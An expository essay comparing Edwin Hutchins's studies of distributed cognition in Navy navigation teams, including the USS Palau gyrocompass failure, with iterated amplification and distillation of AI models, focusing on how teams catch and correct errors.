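# Distributed cognition in ship navigation and cockpits as a model of amplified reasoning

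## What distributed cognition is and why it is compared with amplified AI reasoning

Distributed cognition is the view that thinking can be spread across several people, their tools and their procedures, and that researchers can study it there as well as inside a single head. The field took its current name in the mid-1980s. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist turned cognitive scientist, developed much of it by watching crews navigate US Navy ships and fly airliners. Iterated amplification, proposed in 2018, is a method for getting strong reasoning from an AI model by letting a person consult many copies of it on parts of a problem. Crews and amplified models both produce results that none of their parts could produce alone, so findings about crews may be relevant to amplified models.

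On the open sea, one sailor usually navigates a ship alone. Near a port, where the ship has little room to manoeuvre, the calculations can be too much for one person, so a team takes over. Seifert and Hutchins (1989), in *Learning from Error*, observed such teams on several ships. Every team did its job satisfactorily. Members made errors at a surprisingly high rate, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of them before they could affect the ship, so the final positions gave little sign of them.

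Better training would not have removed the errors, because experienced sailors leave and the novices who replace them learn the work by doing it. A navigation team therefore has to train navigators while it plots the ship's position. Mistakes will happen as long as it does both, so the accuracy of the positions must depend partly on how the team works together.

### The crew as the unit of study

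Hutchins kept cognitive science's usual questions about memory, inference and decision, and its usual answer that cognition consists of passing on and transforming representations. He changed the boundary of the system being studied. In *Cognition, Distributed*, Hutchins (2001) adopts the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's rule that a system's boundary should leave out nothing needed to explain its behaviour, which usually means drawing it where little information crosses. A boundary around one sailor's head fails this test because spoken numbers, written entries and pencil marks constantly cross it.

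The central term is *representational state*, meaning information in a particular form at a particular moment. The direction of a lighthouse is first the angle of a telescopic sight, then three digits on a scale, then a spoken number, and finally a line on a chart. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, defines computation as the propagation of such states across different media, and the definition holds equally for steps inside a head and steps between people. Most of the steps on a ship's bridge happen in the open, where a researcher can record them. Hutchins could therefore describe the team's computation while committing himself to very little about what went on inside each sailor. (Whether a crew with its charts literally has a mind is a further dispute, related to the philosophers' thesis of the extended mind.)

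Hutchins also borrowed a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes from the representations and procedures it uses and from the physical system that carries them out. According to Hutchins, one description of the computational problem fits every known technical form of human navigation, although Western and Micronesian navigators differ in their representations, procedures and equipment. The same distinction makes it reasonable to compare a crew with an AI system, since two systems can face the same kind of problem and be built quite differently.

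Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, name three ways in which a cognitive process can extend beyond one person's head. It can extend across the members of a group, between people and objects, and through time, when the products of earlier work change how later work is done. In a group, who reports to whom largely determines where information goes, and Hollan and colleagues conclude that social organisation is itself a form of cognitive architecture.

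A navigation problem shows how cognition can be distributed across objects and time. Suppose a ship has covered 4,000 yards in 7 minutes and the navigator needs its speed in knots, or nautical miles per hour. The navigator could use algebra, or could use a nomogram, a sheet with three logarithmic scales for distance, time and speed. Logarithmic scales make it possible to divide by lining up points, so the navigator lays a straight edge across the two known values and reads the speed off the third scale, about 17 knots. This only requires reading scales and positioning a ruler, which people do well, and the mistakes people tend to make in algebra cannot occur.

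If the interval is 3 minutes, the navigator doesn't even need the sheet. The speed in knots equals the number of hundreds of yards covered, so 1,500 yards means 15 knots. The rule works because 3 minutes is a twentieth of an hour and twenty times 100 yards is almost a nautical mile. Navigators can use the rule without doing this arithmetic because someone already worked it out.

Hutchins thinks that people with such tools achieve more by using a different mix of skills, so it is slightly wrong to say that the tools amplify their abilities. This distinction matters for the AI proposal. Someone who writes a note and reads it later, for example, uses writing and reading in place of memory, and their memory is no stronger than before. The new mix of skills can also fail in different ways.

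### How the fieldwork was done

According to the MacArthur Foundation's fellowship profile, *Edwin Hutchins* (1985), Hutchins took his doctorate in cultural anthropology in 1978, worked at the Navy's personnel research centre from 1980 to 1988, and then became a professor at the University of California, San Diego. He became interested in navigation more or less by accident. In November 1980 he was aboard a Navy ship to study the men who ran its steam plant. After most of a week below the waterline, he spent the last hours on the bridge, partly to get some fresh air. He logged 61 engine and helm commands there in 75 minutes, but the navigation team interested him more.

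The project proper began in the summer of 1984. Hutchins still expected to study how individuals think in natural settings. He did not see how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over the group until after his first study period at sea.

Hutchins calls his method cognitive ethnography. It combines observation, interviews and recordings, and concentrates on what people do with what they know, and in what order. Seifert and Hutchins made extensive audio recordings on two ships and recorded audio and video on another, all during real operations. The dialogue in *Cognition in the Wild* comes from such recordings, with invented names for the ship and the sailors. Researchers also need to know the trade to tell a routine remark from a correction, and Hutchins had experience navigating racing yachts.

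Hutchins then studied aviation from 1989, sponsored by NASA and Boeing, according to his *Studying Cognition in the Wild*. He took part in the training programmes for two modern airliners. Later, he and his colleagues observed airline flights from the jumpseat, the spare seat behind the pilots, and filmed simulator training sessions.

Recordings like these show in great detail how a crew works. They provide weaker evidence about causes, because nobody on a working ship can change one feature of the team and hold the rest constant. Hollan and colleagues concede that observation sometimes does not constrain their inferences enough, and they propose experiments modelled on natural settings to constrain them further.

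### Amplification and distillation

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from the problem that training a model requires a way to judge its output, which people cannot always provide. People can judge whether a picture shows a cat, but they cannot reliably judge a plan for a city's transit system by looking it over, and finding out how the plan worked in practice might take ten years.

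*Amplification* means making a stronger reasoner by letting a weaker one consult many copies of itself or of a model. Suppose a person has to decide which of two transit designs is better. The person asks one copy of the model to compare how useful the designs are, another to compare their costs, and another to look for risks. The cost question splits into construction and maintenance, and construction splits into finding similar projects and working out how this one differs. The person combines the answers and makes the value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable. The result should be better than one copy's immediate answer.

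It is also slow and expensive. *Distillation* means training one model to produce directly what the amplified system produces slowly. Ajeya Cotra, in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares amplification and distillation to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program in which a long search improved on a network's first guess at a move and the network then learned to predict the search's choice. In the AI proposal, the distilled model becomes the new assistant, the person consults copies of it, and the cycle starts again. At first the model answers at random and the person has to do everything. Once the model learns the simple answers, the person can use them to build slightly harder ones. HCH, a related idealisation, is a person who consults perfect imitations of themselves, each of which can do the same. Cotra adds the condition, which is hard to guarantee, that both steps must preserve the person's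 aims. Otherwise each round could drift further from them.

The 2018 experiments were deliberately small. They used five mathematical tasks, with a short program in place of the person who splits the questions. In one task a fixed rule shuffles up to 64 items, and the model has to find where an item ends up after many rounds. For 16 rounds, the program asks where the item is after 8, and then asks the same question again from there:

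σ¹⁶(x) = σ⁸(σ⁸(x)), where σ is one round of the shuffle and x is the item.

Training this way was at worst modestly slower than training on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. Christiano and colleagues made clear that these results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world problems. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which tasks can be usefully divided is still an open question.

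### What the comparison claims

Few authors, if any, have published a detailed comparison of Hutchins's crews with amplification. The 2018 paper comes closest, in a short passage that likens coordinating copies of a model to organising a team of people. It argues that because human organisations often outperform individuals, a well-coordinated group of copies should outperform one copy. Copies are easier to coordinate than people in some ways, because they can work one after another if a task is hard to do in parallel, and they have no office politics. The group also doesn't need to be efficient, because ten agents that together do 10% better than one already give the model something to learn from.

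Other recent work makes related comparisons. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) compares AI systems with institutions, which get reliable behaviour from unreliable people through audits and separated duties. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of language models with networks of computers. Unlike those two, *Channels and Substrates* (2026) starts from Hutchins, but it applies distributed cognition to AI embedded in the spaces and instruments people work with.

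In both a crew and an amplified model, limited parts produce a strong result because of the way information passes between them. But the argument from organisations concerns performance, whereas the navigation teams are remarkable for removing errors, which is a different kind of strength. A group can do better on average than its members and still be poor at catching their mistakes. In the 2018 shuffling task, accuracy fell slightly with each added level of splitting, because a harder question is answered correctly only if several easier ones are.

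Members of a crew have different duties and experience, whereas copies of one model have had the same training and presumably share many blind spots. Seifert and Hutchins found that the sailor who reads a bearing may treat it as three digits, while the plotter who draws it on the chart has to treat it as a direction and so notices errors that the reader misses. Specialisation is one of the main advantages of human groups, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open how far a group of identical language models, perhaps with different prompts, can gain in a similar way.

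They also see different amounts of each other's work. Hutchins calls the part of the others' work that a team member can see or hear the *horizon of observation*. On a ship's bridge it is wide, and members catch many errors by watching the people around them. The 2018 system's designers deliberately prevented this. They left out the component that would have let questions influence one another, because they thought questions should be independent. Such isolation has advantages, but it can hide a fact the team needs. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes teams of AI agents in which every member passes its own checks and the team is still wrong, because no member holds all the information that decides the answer. On tasks that depended on a hidden event, more reasoning and more roles did not raise the teams' results significantly above chance, but adding one sentence of context solved the tasks.

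Navigation teams and amplified AI systems also differ in how they got their structure. Navigation practice developed over generations, and some of its useful features seem accidental. Novices start by taking readings and later move on to processing them, so the person who receives a bad reading has usually done the job that produced it. Seifert and Hutchins saw no sign that anyone intended this. In amplification, people design the division of labour or a model learns it in training. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), for example, trains a single model to decide when to hand sub-tasks to copies of itself and how to combine the results.

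Distillation has no counterpart on a ship. It discards the division of labour once the answers exist, and the trained model may reach the same answers by a different route. A crew runs its checks every time it works out a position, but a distilled model retains the benefit of checks only to the extent that it has absorbed their results. The model also doesn't learn by watching others make and correct mistakes, as a novice sailor does. In the 2018 scheme, it was trained on questions and final answers.

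The comparison raises the questions of what makes the human systems reliable and whether the same causes are present when the workers are copies of a model that imitates people. On the first question, Seifert and Hutchins propose that to catch an error, someone must have access to it, know what to expect instead, and be paying attention, and that different perspectives expose different errors. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a designer could let every copy read every other copy's work and still have only one perspective, and an artificial system might be reliable through methods no crew could use, such as asking the same question a thousand times.

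The ships in *Learning from Error* are not enough to answer even the question about people. All of those teams performed satisfactorily, so their success doesn't show which of their habits were indispensable. Finding that out also requires studying crews that failed despite having instruments, procedures and colleagues to check them.

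## Fixing a ship's position on the USS Palau

The crew that Hutchins describes in most detail worked on a Navy helicopter carrier he calls the USS Palau. As the ship moved through San Diego harbour, a team of up to ten people worked out its position about every three minutes, according to *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild*. A ship travelling at 10 knots covers about 1,000 yards in three minutes.

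A *bearing* is the direction of a landmark from the ship, in degrees clockwise from north, so a landmark due east has a bearing of 090°. If a sailor finds that a water tower has a bearing of 120°, the ship must lie on a line through the tower at that angle. Navigators call this a *line of position*. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship must be where the two lines cross, a point called a *fix*. Navigators normally draw a third line to test the fix.

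### One cycle, step by step

The cycle starts at the chart, before anyone looks outside. After the previous fix, the plotter, who draws the lines, marked where the ship should be at the next one. The team can use that mark to pick three landmarks that ought to be visible and whose lines will cross at wide angles. Wide angles reduce the effect of errors. A reading that is off by 1° shifts the line from a landmark 2,000 yards away by 35 yards. If two lines cross at a right angle, the fix moves by the same 35 yards, but if they cross at 20°, it moves by about 100. At this stage the information consists of symbols printed on the chart. Surveyors measured the landmarks' positions long ago, so the team doesn't have to.

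Two bearing takers stand outside, one on each side of the bridge, and receive the names of the landmarks by phone. Each has an *alidade*, a telescopic sight with a scale of degrees that follows the ship's gyrocompass. The gyrocompass finds true north with a spinning wheel, so the ship's iron does not disturb it. The bearing taker recognises the water tower, points the sight at it and reads a number off the scale. This turns the tower's direction into the angle of the sight, and then into three digits. The bearing taker does not need to know where north is, which way the ship is heading, or any geometry.

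Someone announces the moment for the sighting over the phone circuit, because all three bearings should be taken from the same position. With two bearing takers and three landmarks, one person has to take two bearings in succession while the ship keeps moving. At 10 knots it moves about 56 yards in ten seconds, so the three lines will rarely meet exactly, even if nobody makes a mistake.

The bearing taker says "one two zero" into the phone. Digits are easy to pass on by voice, and the people at the other end don't need to see the tower. But a spoken number disappears at once, so a recorder writes it in the bearing log and repeats it aloud for the plotter. Because it is written down, nobody has to remember nine digits while the plotter works on the first three. The entry also remains after the alidade's setting changes. The University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*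 notes that each new instrument reading replaces the one before, whereas the chart keeps a permanent record.

The plotter then turns the digits back into a direction, using a tool called a hoey. According to *Hoey Position Plotter*, it has a celluloid half-disc marked with a grid of squares and a scale of degrees, and a jointed arm whose edge runs through the centre. The plotter sets the arm to 120°, lines the squares up with the north-south lines on the chart, and slides the tool until the edge of the arm passes through the symbol for the tower. The plotter then draws a pencil line along the edge, which is the line of position. The ship lies in the opposite direction from the tower, at 300°, but both directions are on the same straight line, so the plotter never has to add or subtract 180. The hoey's designer meant it to remove all calculation from setting an angle.

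Two more lines complete the fix, and the three lines usually form a small triangle. Meanwhile, another sailor reads the depth from the *fathometer*, an echo sounder, and the team can compare it with the depth printed on the chart at the fixed position.

Finally, the plotter projects the ship's position forward to the next fix. If the ship is holding its course and speed, this takes no arithmetic. The plotter opens a pair of dividers to the distance between the last two fixes and steps off the same distance ahead. If the ship has just changed to 12 knots, the three-minute rule gives 1,200 yards. The new pencil mark helps the team choose the next landmarks and gives them a prediction to compare with the next fix.

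The crew solves a trigonometry problem without anyone doing trigonometry. Each person matches a name to an object, reads a scale, copies a number or lines up an edge. In *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, Hutchins (2010) generalises this, arguing that high-level cognition comes from simple mental processes applied to signs, words and inscriptions, in an arrangement that a culture has worked out. The claim fits the fix cycle very well, but the cycle is an unusually favourable case because navigators had centuries to find steps this easy.

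A lone navigator can do all of this work. *The American Practical Navigator*, a standard manual, describes a military team with bearing takers, a bearing book and someone to write in it, and a civilian navigator who often takes the bearings and plots them straight onto the chart. The civilian method does without several people and the bearing book. But fewer people see each number, and there is no separate record of the bearings to check if a line later looks wrong.

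### What the third line adds

Suppose that three landmarks each lie 2,000 yards from the ship: a lighthouse at 000°, a chimney at 060° and the water tower at 120°. If all the readings are right, the lines meet at the ship. Now suppose the bearing taker reads the tower as 130°. The plotter draws a line through the tower at the wrong angle, and it misses the ship by

2,000 × sin 10° ≈ 347 yards.

If the team had used only the lighthouse and the tower, the two lines would have crossed about 450 yards north of the ship. That is almost half the distance the ship covers between fixes at 10 knots. Two lines that aren't parallel always cross somewhere, so the team could not have seen the error on the chart.

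The line from the chimney still passes through the ship, so it misses the false crossing, and the three lines form a triangle with sides of about 370, 420 and 450 yards. Anyone who has seen a few ordinary fixes will notice a triangle this large.

The triangle doesn't show which bearing is wrong. Each corner is where one pair of lines crosses, and one corner is the true position, but nothing in the drawing distinguishes it from the other two. To identify it, the plotter can compare the corners with the ship's projected position. If the ship should be close to the corner where the lighthouse and chimney lines cross, the tower bearing is probably wrong, and the plotter can ask for it again. Small errors are harder to identify. A misreading of 1° shifts the line by 35 yards, less than the ship moves in ten seconds at 10 knots, so it can look like an ordinary timing error.

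### An error that all three bearings share

The three-line test works best when each error affects only one bearing. On the Palau, all the bearings depended on the same gyrocompass. If the compass is 5° off, every reading is 5° off, however carefully the bearing takers work. An error in an input that several checks share is called a *common-source error*.

Often the lines still form a triangle. With the lighthouse, chimney and tower in the earlier positions, a compass that reads 5° too high produces a triangle with sides of about 200 yards. The ship lies about 174 yards outside the nearest side, so a plotter who puts it in the middle of the triangle will be wrong by about 230 yards. Naval officers knew about this problem by 1908, when *Instantaneous Position Plotter and Course Indicator* warned that the centre is a reasonable guess only if the landmarks are about equally distant and equally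 spaced around the ship. In general, for an observer facing each landmark in turn, the true position is on the same side of every line, at a distance from the line proportional to the distance of that landmark. A navigator can use this rule to recover both the position and the compass error.

The 1908 article also states the assumption that if the three lines meet in a point, the compass has no error. This assumption can fail. For example, a ship could be at the southernmost point of a circle with a radius of 1,000 yards, with a lighthouse at the northernmost point, 2,000 yards away on a bearing of 000°. Two towers also stand on the circle, each about 1,530 yards from the ship, on bearings of 320° and 040°. If the compass reads 5° too high, the bearing takers report 325°, 005° and 045°. The plotter draws the three lines, and they meet in a point about 174 yards almost due west of the ship's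 true position.

This follows from the *inscribed-angle theorem*. When two points on a circle are seen from a third point on it, the angle between them is half what it would be from the centre. The angle therefore stays the same as the observer moves along the circle, as long as the observer doesn't pass either point.

A shared compass error leaves the angles between the landmarks unchanged. From the ship, the lighthouse is 40° from each tower. The reported bearings of the lighthouse and each tower also differ by 40°, because the 5° error cancels out in the subtraction. By the theorem, these angles are the same at every point on the ship's stretch of the circle, so they can't show where on that stretch the ship is. The crew can only determine that from the compass bearings, which are all off by 5°.

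The theorem also gives the size of the error. Turning a line by 5° around a landmark on the circle moves the line's other crossing with the circle by 10°, measured from the centre. All three lines turn by the same amount in the same direction, so they all arrive at the same false point. The straight-line distance to it is

2 × 1,000 × sin 5° ≈ 174 yards.

The crew of a ship that really was at the false point, with a perfect compass, would report the same three bearings, so even the most careful plotting cannot distinguish the two cases.

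Landmarks seldom lie on a perfect circle with the ship, but a wrong fix can look good even when they are only close to one. If the lighthouse were 100 yards farther north, its line would miss the crossing of the other two by only about 9 yards, less than a 1° misreading would usually produce. A plotter would probably take this for an excellent fix. *Navigational Errors* defines accuracy as agreement with the correct value and precision as how finely a value is stated, so this fix is precise but not accurate.

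Catching the error requires information that doesn't come from the compass. The projected position is not much help if the compass was already wrong at the previous fix, because the projection starts from that fix. Radar might help, and so might the depth of the water, if the bottom slopes enough for the depth to differ noticeably over 174 yards. A contributor to *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a discussion on a forum for professional mariners, watched the same bridge routine on US Navy ships from 1972 to 1987. The contributor says that a second team, in the ship's combat information center, plotted the position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a backup in case the bearing takers suddenly lost sight of land. Such a plot would be independent of the gyrocompass if it used radar distances, but might not be if it used radar bearings.

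### How the team catches its errors

Most errors on the bridge were presumably more ordinary, such as a misread scale, the wrong landmark or a misheard digit. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins don't count these errors, either by kind or by who caught them, and they give no figure for the rate they call "surprisingly high".

The researchers' claim that the teams caught virtually all of the errors is also harder to establish than the claim that errors were common. The researchers could record an uncaught error only if they noticed it themselves, and they worked mostly from the same numbers and conversations as the teams. They too might have missed a compass error that left the lines meeting in a point. The ships arrived safely, which makes large uncorrected errors unlikely, but their safe arrival is weak evidence about small ones.

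According to Seifert and Hutchins, whether people catch an error depends on access, knowledge, attention and perspective. For example, a bearing taker might read the water tower's bearing as 130° instead of 120°.

To catch an error, someone else must first have access to it or to some trace of it, which depends on their horizon of observation. The plotter cannot see the scale on the alidade, but hears the bearing and sees the resulting line. The bearing taker can see both the scale and the tower, but not the line. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, reports that he also stresses how open the tools are. A person standing by the chart can watch a line go down in the wrong place. If the plotter worked out the position on a pocket calculator, bystanders would see only the answer.

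Access is useful only to someone who knows the process or has some expectation of the result. The projected position gives almost anyone at the chart such an expectation. The plotter has usually worked as a bearing taker and knows from experience how the scale can be misread. Senior members of the team can also help with a junior's job or take it over. According to AcaWiki, people helped each other so often that the real division of labour on the bridge looked very little like the official one.

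This overlap mostly runs in one direction, since a new bearing taker has never been a plotter. The usual career path should therefore protect better against juniors' mistakes than against seniors', although Seifert and Hutchins don't test this. A novice may still catch a senior's slip made within sight or hearing.

The third condition is *attention*. The plotter cannot finish a three-line fix without seeing whether the lines meet, so the check is part of the work. Watching a neighbour, however, depends on whatever attention is left over from a person's own job. Seifert and Hutchins point out that when the workload is heavy, people under stress make more errors and their colleagues have less time to notice them.

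*Perspective* determines which errors a person can notice, even with full access. Suppose the ship is heading north and the bearing taker on its right-hand side reports 310° instead of 130°. That side faces east, so every landmark in view should have a bearing between 000° and 180°. Anyone who thought of 310° as a direction would see that it was impossible. But bearing takers often worked as what Seifert and Hutchins call "meter readers". They knew what the numbers were for but had little reason to think about it, so they passed on errors they could have caught.

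One remedy is to change the gyrocompass display, which showed the bearing takers only part of the scale. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing the full 360° circle as a reminder that the numbers are directions. They caution that this could also cause errors, because a person who knows what a reading ought to be may see the expected number instead of the real one.

This would do more harm than an ordinary misreading. Suppose the ship has drifted off course and the tower is really at 126°, while the projected position implies 120°. A bearing taker who knows the projection might glance at the scale and report 120°. The new line would then seem to confirm the projection that had influenced the reading. A bearing taker who thinks only about digits will report more absurd numbers, but those numbers are independent of what the people at the chart believe. Seifert and Hutchins treat the choice as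 a trade-off that depends on the circumstances, which seems right. The plotter will almost certainly notice a gross error like 310° anyway, so in that case independence wastes little more than the time it takes to repeat the reading.

### Finding the cause and teaching the novice

After noticing that something is wrong, the team may also need to find out why. Seifert and Hutchins describe a case from one of the ships they studied. At noon the ship was directly west of a harbour entrance, and someone asked a novice navigator how far west it should go to be back in harbour by 1600. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour entrance. A more experienced quartermaster (the Navy's term for a navigation specialist) was watching and objected that the ship would not keep going west until it reached that point if it had to be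 back by 1600.

In a hypothetical example, the ship makes 10 knots and is already 10 nautical miles out. The novice mistakenly puts the mark 40 miles out, so the ship would need three hours to get there and four to return, and would arrive at 1900. The correct method is to set aside the one hour needed to return from the present position and split the other three hours equally between going farther out and coming back, so the ship should turn round after an hour and a half.

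The quartermaster could catch this mistake because the novice was working with dividers on an open chart, where his wrong method was as visible as his wrong answer. His method also showed that he knew how to turn time into distance, and it showed what he was missing. According to Seifert and Hutchins, a senior who recognises what a novice does and doesn't understand can fit the explanation to it.

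Senior sailors don't always have time to explain an error. In the middle of a fix cycle, the person who notices it usually has another job to finish, and may only complain or order the sailor to do better. A dedicated teacher would give better explanations, but then two people would be doing the work of one. But people nearby hear the correction, so several sailors can learn from one sailor's mistake. They also learn how to correct others, which they will need to do when they move up.

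This is why errors have some value for the team. UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 6*, a study guide from Hutchins's university, includes a question about why some errors might be better than none. A plausible answer is that a team that never made errors would get no practice in finding them and would be badly prepared when one occurred. This argument applies only to errors the team catches. Seifert and Hutchins note that uncorrected practice makes a person more familiar with the wrong way of doing things, and so more likely to repeat it.

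### The evaluator

On some ships, one person, the *evaluator*, was responsible for checking. The evaluator was a qualified navigator who watched the others do the computation but did none of it. Seifert and Hutchins compare the role to that of a ship's captain or the senior captain in an airliner's cockpit, who also monitor a task more than they perform it.

The evaluator's most important job was to judge how well the result fitted the physical world. Seifert and Hutchins thought nobody would do this reliably without an evaluator. The people inside the cycle mostly compare representations with each other, such as a number with a log entry or a fix with a projection, and these can agree and still be wrong. In the example of the shared compass error, every line on the chart looks perfect, so the plotter has no reason to doubt it. An evaluator who looked outside and saw a buoy on the wrong side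 of the ship would have one.

A skilled navigator who serves only as evaluator is not taking bearings or plotting, so someone less skilled may be doing that work and making more mistakes. Seifert and Hutchins also observed that the evaluator on one ship often caught errors much later than someone taking part in the computation could have. By then the plotter may have drawn the line and projected the next position from it.

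The other safeguards also have drawbacks. People who can hear each other's work are more likely to catch mistakes, but also more likely to be distracted. Teaching everyone several jobs improves diagnosis but takes more training. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify these trade-offs, so their study cannot show how much checking a team should have, or which safeguard it could drop with the least harm.

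Overlapping knowledge helps the crew catch misread numbers, and Hutchins concludes that it also makes the system "very robust in the face of individual component failure" (quoted by AcaWiki). In the ordinary fix cycle, the failing component is usually a person who has made a slip, which a colleague can correct in seconds. Losing an instrument is a harder test, which the Palau's crew faced when the gyrocompass failed as the ship was entering harbour.

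## The gyrocompass failure and the crew's improvised method

The Palau was entering a narrow channel in San Diego harbour when an engineering breakdown cut off the ship's steam and disabled the main gyrocompass. Hutchins was on the bridge, recording the navigation team on video. He analysed the crew's response in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) and later in *Cognition in the Wild*.

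The crew could still see the landmarks and draw on the chart, but the scales on the alidades no longer showed directions from true north. Without the gyrocompass, a bearing taker can measure only the *relative bearing*, the angle clockwise from the ship's bow to the landmark. The plotter cannot use this angle until someone works out which way the bow is pointing.

The magnetic compass at the helm station shows this, but it needs two corrections. *Variation* is the angle between magnetic north and true north, and it depends on where the ship is. *Deviation* is usually a smaller error, which comes from the magnetism of the ship itself. It changes as the ship turns, so sailors measure it on different headings and post the results on a card near the compass. *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight* gives the full calculation as

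TB = C + D + V + RB,

where TB is the true bearing of the landmark, C the compass heading, D the deviation, V the variation and RB the relative bearing. Corrections to the east are positive and corrections to the west are negative.

### The new arithmetic

Suppose the compass reads 225°, the deviation on that heading is 3° east, the variation is 14° east, and a bearing taker measures a relative bearing of 241°. The first three terms give the ship's true heading:

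225 + 3 + 14 = 242°.

Adding the relative bearing gives 242 + 241 = 483°. A full circle is 360°, so the navigator subtracts 360 and gets a true bearing of 123°.

With a working gyrocompass, the bearing taker would have read 123° directly from the scale. The improvised method takes three additions and often a subtraction for each landmark, so a three-line fix needs nine additions on top of the crew's usual work.

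Someone with time to study the formula could reduce this work. If the ship holds its heading, the first three terms are the same for every landmark, so the crew can add them once and then add each relative bearing to the total. This takes five additions instead of nine. The crew also has less to remember and say, because one person can work out the total, 242°, and announce it once instead of passing on three numbers for every landmark.

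The order of the additions matters too. The number 242 is the ship's true heading, which a navigator can compare with the direction of the channel on the chart. A sailor who started by adding the variation to the relative bearing would get 255, which isn't the direction of anything on the chart, so nobody would be likely to notice if it were wrong.

Grouping the terms means that a mistake in the heading puts all three lines off by the same angle. The heading must also be up to date. If the ship swings 2° between the compass reading and a sighting, that bearing will be 2° out, even if everyone reads and adds correctly.

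### Thirty-eight lines without deviation

The crew began with what Hutchins describes as a "rather chaotic search" through different ways of doing the sums and sharing out the work. For 38 lines of position, they tried variations on C + V + RB, which leaves out deviation. That is almost thirteen three-line fixes, or more than half an hour if the crew kept to its usual interval.

In the example above, leaving out deviation gives a bearing of 120° instead of 123°. That 3° error shifts the line from a landmark 2,000 yards away by about 105 yards. It is a common-source error, because every bearing in the fix is missing the same 3°. With the lighthouse, chimney and tower from the earlier example, the lines would form a triangle with sides of about 120 yards, and the ship would be outside it.

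Deviation depends on the heading, so the omission may have caused little error until the ship turned. This could partly explain why the crew plotted so many lines before anyone found the fault. Hutchins reports that the triangles were growing when the plotter began looking for an explanation.

At first the plotter looked for the wrong kind of fault. He complained and swore about the monstrous triangles he kept getting, and said he was trying to work out which line was off. The team rechecked the lines, testing at least one possible source of error for each, but found nothing. Looking for one bad line makes sense when someone has misread a scale, but it was unlikely to help here, because a sailor could do every addition correctly and still get three wrong bearings.

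The plotter then experimented with the hoey, the plotting tool with a jointed arm. He laid it roughly along a line he had already drawn, held a finger at the landmark as a pivot, and turned the arm slightly clockwise. A line drawn at the new angle would have made the triangle smaller. He did the same at a second landmark, with the same result.

He said the third bearing, "one two zero", to himself, picked up the hoey and began moving its arm towards 120°. Then he drew a sharp breath, put the tool down, looked up and said, "I know what he's doing!" He went to the helm station, looked at the deviation card and came back saying "add three to everything". He redrew the three lines with 3° added to each bearing and got the small triangle he wanted.

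That triangle was better evidence than it would have been if the plotter had turned the lines until they met. He took the 3° figure from the card, which sailors had prepared without knowledge of this fix, and the lines on the chart then agreed with it.

The bearing timer, the sailor who called for the sightings, overheard the plotter and asked whether they were adding three because they were taking relative bearings. The plotter said no, they were adding three because the ship was on a southwest heading. If the timer had been right, the crew should have kept adding three until the gyrocompass was working again. But because the number depended on the heading, it could change at the next turn, and a crew that kept adding three would then have replaced one common-source error with another.

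### What the plotter's hands contributed

*Cognition in the Wild* does not explain how the plotter found the missing term. Hutchins admits this in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, where he also accepts the criticism that the book said almost nothing about the navigators' bodies. A Santa Fe Institute grant later paid for him to digitise the videos and study them again. According to his project page, *Robust Embodied Navigation*, the main hypothesis was that the team could adapt partly because of how navigators use their bodies.

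The videos show navigators representing a possible line of position in five ways. They look at the chart and imagine the line, draw it in the air with a finger, trace it on the chart with a finger, lay the hoey roughly in place, or align the hoey exactly and draw the line in pencil. Only the pencil line is officially part of the job. The other methods are quicker and leave no mark, so a navigator can try several possibilities without committing to any.

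Turning the arm of a hoey clockwise moves it towards larger numbers. Hutchins suggests that the plotter was still anticipating a small clockwise turn when he looked at the scale a few seconds later. Combining the felt movement with the visible numbers, he saw that the bearing should be slightly more than 120°. Deviation is a small number that navigators add to a compass heading, so he could then recognise that it was missing.

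Hutchins calls the part about anticipation speculation. The video doesn't show exactly where the arm was when the plotter stopped, or which numbers he had read. It also cannot show the last step, from "a small number is missing" to "the number is deviation", a step Hutchins attributes to ordinary association.

Hutchins supports the idea with a 1964 laboratory experiment by Glucksberg, in which people had to fix a candle to a wall using only matches and a cardboard box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf. People who solved the problem touched the box more than those who failed, and it was always the last thing they touched before the solution came to them. This makes it more plausible that handling things can lead to an insight, but people might also touch the box because they already half suspect it is useful.

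A simpler account fits the navigation video about as well. The plotter tried two lines, saw that both needed to turn the same way, and concluded that the bearings had a shared error. On this account, he still needed the hoey and the chart to try the lines, but no sensation had to carry over from one movement to the next. Choosing between the two accounts would require many more cases, including some where navigators turned the hoey the same way but had no insight.

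### Whether anyone designed the solution

The team eventually settled into a stable way of working. Hutchins thinks it looks like the kind of solution one would hope for from a designer, but he argues that nobody designed it. Some parts of the crew's response seem to have come from conscious reflection, but he says the division of labour came from individuals adjusting to what their own tasks seemed to require at the time. The participants may have understood the arrangement once it existed, but in his view the team as a whole arrived at it before any member recognised it.

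An invented example shows how this could happen. A recorder has written down a relative bearing and, to save time, adds the variation while he waits for the compass heading. The plotter receives the partly finished sum and finishes it. If this goes smoothly, they do the same for the next landmark, and after a few rounds they have a division of labour that neither planned. Charles Bazerman, who contributed to the same review symposium on the book as Keller, remarks on how quickly the improvised procedures became regular.

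The rival explanation is that one member of the crew worked out a better arrangement and got the others to follow it. If he had done this openly, the recording would include his instructions about who should do what. Private planning is harder to rule out, because recordings of speech and movement are much better evidence of what people proposed than of what they worked out privately. The plotter, for example, could have noticed that one order of working was easier and steered the others towards it through what he asked for next, without mentioning a plan.

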